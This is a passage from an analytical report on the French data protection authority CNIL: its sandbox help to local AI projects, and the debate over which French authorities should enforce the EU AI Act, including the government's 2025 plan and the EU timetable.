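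He said the enhanced support lasts six months, with a meeting every fortnight or every month. The CNIL and the organisation agree on a list of problems, such as how to encrypt a database or transfer data securely, and work through them one by one. The project must be fairly advanced, and the organisation must commit enough staff. The CNIL can take only a handful of projects because they take up so much of its staff's time, but it publishes what it learns for others to use. Some applicants had not been sure that their project was legal, and he thought a local authority would not want to be in that position.

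The sandbox on public services worked in much the same way. The CNIL selected four projects in December 2023 and published results for three in April 2025. One was Ekonom'IA, from Nantes Métropole, the authority for the Nantes urban area. It compares a household's water consumption with that of a similar household and gives advice on the bill. *Projet Ekonom-IA* (Péronne and Baron, 2024) lists the data protection officer, a data scientist, an IT specialist and someone from the water department among the team members.

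The CNIL's *Bac à sable « IA et services publics »* (2025) sets out what came of the work, which ran from January to July 2024:

- **Legal basis.** Nantes could rely on its public task of supplying water, so it did not need consent. But customers' contracts did not mention training an algorithm, so it had to check that this new use was compatible with the original one.
- **Access to data.** To find similar households, Nantes needed data that other authorities held, and tax secrecy stood in the way. The CNIL brought in those authorities and the state's digital directorate, DINUM. They identified a promising legal route but did not settle the matter.
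- **Anonymity.** Nantes tested two methods on fictitious data, and both preserved the statistical patterns it needed. Real data could be harder to anonymise, because a very high reading may point to a single building, and a household with many children may stand out.
- **Rights.** Nantes planned to tell customers about the project on their bills. It might have been able to exclude their right to object, but it chose to keep it.

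In March 2025 the project was still not in use, and Nantes was working with fictitious data. This supports the complaint about slow rules better than the arguments over cameras do. The project was modest and useful, and the CNIL helped for months but could not lift tax secrecy. Unlike the Linky suppliers, however, Nantes found the problem before it had built a system around data it had no right to use.

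In one of the two other projects, France Travail, the public employment service, was developing a tool that suggests training courses for job seekers. The CNIL concluded that the tool would not make fully automated decisions if the agency's advisers understood how it worked and had the time and freedom to reject its suggestions. That conclusion might no longer hold if advisers always offered the first course on the list.

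The Paris transport operator RATP was studying sensors that measure distance with light and show people's outlines but usually not their faces. The CNIL found that the images were not anonymous where ordinary surveillance cameras covered the same space, because someone could match them with the camera footage, even if no one actually did.

### The cost of a secure system

Meunier asked whether cities should write their specifications for AI systems together, since a small town has little bargaining power with a large supplier. Dutheillet de Lamothe supported the idea and told an anecdote about ministries that wanted to use AI to find and solve problems in large amounts of sensitive data.

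One ministry received a quote of about €250,000 to start training a system on locked-down computers, while a cloud service would have cost €32,000. The CNIL encouraged four ministries to share the secure system, so that each would pay only €50,000 and then train it further for its own needs.

He named no ministries and gave the figures only once. The figures are also rough, because four payments of €50,000 come to €200,000, less than the original quote. The story illustrates how sharing can make security affordable, but it is not evidence of what such systems generally cost.

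Running a language model locally improves privacy because the data stays on machines that the administration controls. In its advice to France Travail, which had installed a model locally, the CNIL warned that running one on a supplier's network could compromise the confidentiality of personal data.

But he conceded that pooling carries a risk because it lets more people reach the data. The CNIL advises companies against putting their data together on the same computers. He wanted the most sensitive services, such as municipal police and social services, to keep their trained models on computers they own and run. Sharing the basic system is therefore safer than sharing the data. His anecdote does not quite follow this advice, since the ministries in the transcript store their data on shared servers. They would presumably need strict barriers between each ministry's data.

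Running an AI system locally does not by itself make it safe, and a city that cannot maintain its own servers may gain little by moving its AI onto them. In 2025 the CNIL carried out 17 security inspections at 15 local authorities and their contractors. It repeatedly found servers with obsolete operating systems and poor management of passwords and access rights, regardless of the authority's size.

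### Lawyers and engineers in a city's AI office

Meunier also proposed an AI office for Paris, led by a lawyer, with engineers working on selected projects. He suggested merging it with the service responsible for personal data. Dutheillet de Lamothe said that the CNIL would never tell a local authority how to organise itself, but that the office should combine legal and engineering skills, because its staff would have to apply the law to systems that are hard to understand. He also thought it made sense to bring responsibility for AI and the GDPR together.

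He touched on a difficulty with the merger but did not resolve it. A data protection officer advises the city's departments and keeps some distance from their operations. If the same office chose AI projects and helped build them, the officer could end up judging their own work. Paris could avoid this by letting the officer work alongside the engineers without being responsible for the project, much as the Nantes team brought officer and engineers together.

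Data protection officers already do some of this work. In a 2025 survey that the CNIL carried out with the labour ministry and a professional association, 60% said they were often involved in AI projects. They also reported a strong need for support and for more technical and legal training.

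## Who should enforce the EU AI Act in France

The EU AI Act leaves each member state to choose the authorities that will enforce much of it. At the Paris hearing in September 2024, Komitès asked about an Assemblée nationale report from that February, which had recommended making the CNIL a high authority for data protection whose work would include AI. She wondered whether the idea had failed. Dutheillet de Lamothe said it had not, and explained why he thought the CNIL should supervise the parts of the act in which personal data is central.

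### His argument for the CNIL

He began by arguing that the risks of AI are directly proportional to how much personal data a system uses and how sensitive that data is. He said a system that predicts where rain will fall and when the Seine will flood can grow to any size without any risk to individuals. Once a system handles personal data, the risk depends on whether the data is about shoe sizes or about health, religion and opinions.

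He also saw a large overlap between the two laws. When an organisation wants to use biometric checks, augmented cameras for security or software that screens CVs, the CNIL already asks how it has analysed the risks and what it will do to offset them, as well as about transparency, people's rights and security. The same questions would arise about the same systems under the AI Act, so he thought it made sense for the CNIL to deal with both laws together.

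His last, practical point was that the CNIL had about 30 inspectors, who could in principle check any computer in France that holds personal data. Few of the computers they checked in 2024 ran AI, but he expected that to change over the next 20 years. An inspector already on site could then recognise a use that the AI Act bans. He admitted that 30 people were not many for so many machines. The figure is plausible, because according to the CNIL's annual report for 2025, 18% of its staff, or about 55 people, work in the directorate for inspections and sanctions, some of them on sanctions.

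Dutheillet de Lamothe cited support from the Assemblée nationale, the Conseil d'État, the Sénat (Parliament's upper house) and the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman. In the Ville de Paris transcript, he says they all reached the same conclusion in their reports, after finding that the principles of the GDPR had much in common with the rules on AI. But common principles do not determine who should enforce them, since two regulators can also coordinate. The Conseil d'État was also not disinterested, because both he and Denis belonged to it.

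Dutheillet de Lamothe was putting forward the CNIL's position rather than a personal one. Denis had already made the case to the government in public, and Botchorichvili's *France*, an article on the CNIL's priorities, reported that the CNIL was signalling that it was ready to become the AI regulator. Dutheillet de Lamothe told the councillors that the CNIL could only give its opinion. The government would choose the regulator and put a bill to Parliament for a vote.

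### The AI risks he named

He said the main risks of using AI were fabricated content, bias that could become discriminatory, and loss of confidentiality. As an example of lost confidentiality, he mentioned press reports that ChatGPT had reproduced a company's program code on the other side of the world. The example does not fit his premise very well, because program code may be a trade secret but usually contains little personal data.

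No statement by him on catastrophic misuse of AI, or on people losing control of it, has been found. The hearing was about city services, and nobody asked him about either risk.

Denis gave deputies a longer list on 17 December 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 24* (2025). It included automated decisions nobody can explain, the manipulation of information, and harm to mental health, especially among young people. A chatbot can harm a teenager through what it tells them, even if it holds little data about them.

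### Dangers that do not depend on personal data

His premise is wrong as a general claim about AI, and the flood forecast is a counter-example. The forecast may contain no names, but if it is wrong and the city relies on it, people may not leave their homes in time. Software that controls a machine or a water network can also injure people without processing any personal data. The CNIL's *Entry into force of the European AI Regulation* (2024) confirms that the act's aims include protecting health and safety.

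The same goes for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. They can memorise personal data, but a model that helps an attacker find flaws in software would be just as dangerous even if its developer had removed every name from the training data.

Even for CV screening, "directly proportional" is an overstatement. A tool that looks only at an applicant's postcode and years of experience uses very little data but could unfairly reject thousands of people. The employer might need to collect more sensitive data to find out whether the tool disadvantages disabled applicants.

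His best reply is that he wanted the CNIL to supervise only the uses of AI that involve a lot of personal data, not to enforce the whole act. The premise is a much better argument for dividing the work that way than for giving the CNIL all of it. If another authority supervised CV software, an employer would answer to the CNIL about the applicants' data and to that authority about the software, and the two might disagree.

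The CNIL also has contacts in almost every kind of organisation. The number of organisations with a data protection officer rose from 39,500 in 2018 to 96,097 in 2023, according to *Réponses de Marie-Laure Denis au questionnaire*. Denis wants these officers to take a leading role in applying the AI Act, and a new regulator would have to build such a network from nothing.

### The case for sector regulators

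The economy ministry instead mostly kept each industry with the regulator it already had. Mondaq's *AI regulation distribution of responsibilities between French national authorities* quotes the ministry's enterprise directorate, the DGE, which wanted to rely on authorities "with sectoral competence or relevance". A bank, for example, already answers to the financial supervisor, the ACPR, which understands lending better than the CNIL does.

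There is also a case for putting the consumer protection directorate, the DGCCRF, in the lead. The AI Act borrows much of its method from product safety law, in which "market surveillance" authorities check goods on sale and can act against dangerous ones. Denis acknowledged in the annual report that this work was new to the CNIL, which set up an internal working group in 2025 to learn from authorities that already do it. The AI Act and the GDPR may raise similar questions, but enforcing the AI Act takes more than knowledge of the GDPR.

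The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, is taking on both AI and data protection enforcement. In its summary of 2025, the EDPS (2026) reports that it chose to keep the two functionally, and strictly, separate. This supports giving both laws to one body, but it gives less support to Dutheillet de Lamothe's idea of an inspector who checks compliance with both on the same visit.

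The CNIL also has little time to enforce a new law. It received no new posts in 2026 and planned to devote half of that year's inspections and enforcement to data security, according to its *Annual report* (2026).

### The government's scheme

On 9 September 2025 the government published its enforcement plan, which gave the CNIL a large share of the supervision. The table below is based on DGCCRF and DGE (2025) and shows who would supervise most of the "high-risk" uses, which the act allows under strict conditions.

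| Use of AI | Proposed authority |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Defence and security officials in two ministries |
| Education | CNIL |
| Vocational training | DGCCRF |
| Employment and managing workers | CNIL |
| Essential public and private services | CNIL, with the ACPR for financial institutions |
| Law enforcement | CNIL |
| Border control | CNIL |
| Justice | The highest courts for the courts' own systems, CNIL for others |
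| Democratic processes | CNIL and Arcom, the media regulator |

The CNIL would also supervise biometrics. It would have no role in only one broad area, critical infrastructure, where the main danger is physical. The plan's division of responsibilities is therefore roughly consistent with Dutheillet de Lamothe's argument.

Seventeen existing authorities would share the work. *EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis on the AI Regulation website, counts 15 uses of AI for the CNIL to oversee, 14 for the DGCCRF and seven for Arcom, and warns that so many shared responsibilities will need close coordination. The DGE, not the CNIL, would coordinate strategy, and the DGCCRF would coordinate day-to-day operations. Goodwin (2025) notes that the DGE would also represent France at European level. Two technical bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, would provide expertise to all the authorities.

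The plan would give the CNIL most of the responsibilities he asked for, including biometrics, CV screening and the police's use of AI. The CNIL would also check for banned uses, such as social scoring, but would share its powers under the act with the DGCCRF and Arcom. The February 2024 report had recommended making the CNIL a high authority for AI, but the plan did not do so. There is no evidence that his own advocacy made the difference, since the CNIL had been making the same case through its chair.

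### The bill in Parliament

The plan depends on Parliament, which has been slow to act. Parliament was already showing caution in March 2025. The Sénat had amended a bill on simplifying economic life in a way that touched on AI regulation, and Terlier and Bothorel (2025), in *Amendement n° CS224*, called the changes premature because the AI Act already divided the work among several authorities. Their amendment, which restored the government's text, passed.

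The government then planned to name the authorities in a bill adapting French law to EU law, but *EU AI Act Implementation* reports that the government withdrew those provisions before the bill went to Parliament. The Sénat passed the bill at first reading on 18 February 2026 (Sénat, *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, 2026). Yet in May the CNIL's annual report described the plan as under examination in Parliament. The provisions may have returned by amendment or in another bill.

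The CNIL's own accounts from that month are also slightly inconsistent. The CNIL wrote on its website that it was "already designated" to monitor banned uses, but in the annual report Denis described all its AI roles as subject to Parliament's confirmation. The report is probably more reliable. It is unclear whether Parliament had confirmed the plan by December 2026.

The CNIL's role in protecting fundamental rights is more secure. In 2025 it officially became one of the authorities responsible for this under the act, alongside the DGCCRF and the Défenseur des droits, according to Bird & Bird's *Is there a specific enacted legislation regulating AI in your jurisdiction?* The role lets it warn about high-risk systems and check them, but is narrower than supervising a whole market.

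The government has also issued a decree creating a body called Ariane. Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems* describes it as the successor to the digital directorate DINUM, although its full name includes the words "reference authority" for AI. Ariane will guide how public institutions use AI.

### The EU's timetable

France's delay has mattered less than it might have, because the EU has postponed some of the duties that the CNIL would enforce. The main dates are:

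- **1 August 2024:** the act entered into force.
- **2 February 2025:** the bans on certain uses began to apply.
- **2 August 2025:** member states were supposed to have named their authorities. France missed this deadline.
- **2 August 2026:** transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and generated content began to apply, as Wery (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle : à partir du 2 août 2026, la transparence devient obligatoire*, explains. The European Commission also gained powers over general-purpose models.

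The rules on high-risk systems were also due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Sénat explained in a report on the EU's digital proposals that the technical standards were late, so the EU hurriedly negotiated a delay to some obligations. The agreement of May 2026 postponed the timetable, removed some double regulation and targeted sexual deepfakes (Wery, 2026, *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*).

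The CNIL has little authority over general-purpose models under the AI Act, whatever Parliament decides. The Commission's AI Office can now evaluate large models itself, according to 24matins' *AI Act : l’Union européenne obtient enfin de vrais leviers* (2026). *L'UE a mis en œuvre de nouveaux pouvoirs*, an article on a French software developers' website, adds that the Commission can order a company to fix a model, take it off the EU market, or pay a fine of up to 3% of its annual turnover. The CNIL can still act under the GDPR if a model contains personal data.

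At the Paris hearing, Vallet said the CNIL had many questions about how the act would work and hoped to understand this better in two years. By then, the EU had postponed part of the act, and France had still not clearly settled which authorities would enforce it.

### Innovation and European competitiveness

Dutheillet de Lamothe did not want people to say in 20 years that the United States had the technology giants and Europe had the GDPR. He called this a caricature. He said the CNIL would not give up the rights it was created to protect, but that it also wanted Europe to innovate and compete.

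When Komitès asked why France had been slow to train people in AI, he answered tentatively that it did train good engineers, whom the rest of the world then poached, but that it lacked popular products. France already depended on foreign browsers, search engines and phone operating systems, and he thought AI would spread through the population only if there were a French ChatGPT. This helps his case against the caricature, because American companies dominated those markets long before the GDPR applied.

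Guillaume Kasbarian, a deputy from President Macron's party, raised businesses' concerns with Denis in December 2025. He called AI a formidable source of growth and asked how regulation would let the French industry develop at least as fast as its neighbours'. He also asked how some twenty authorities would divide the work. The second question is reasonable, since a small company may struggle to find out which authority it answers to.

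Denis rejected the idea that regulation had caused Europe's lag in AI. She said that most of the AI rules did not yet apply, and that Europe attracted only 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 50% for the United States and 40% for China. The first point is true of the AI Act, although investors may react to a law before it applies. The venture capital figures show the size of the funding gap but not its cause.

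Bernard (2025), by contrast, argues in *AI is law* that unregulated "freedom", supposedly good for innovation, has often meant abandoning democratic principles and leaving society to the large companies that control the technology. Anyone who agrees with him may think the CNIL worries too much about looking hostile to business. Its decision to shelve the scraping register somewhat supports that view.
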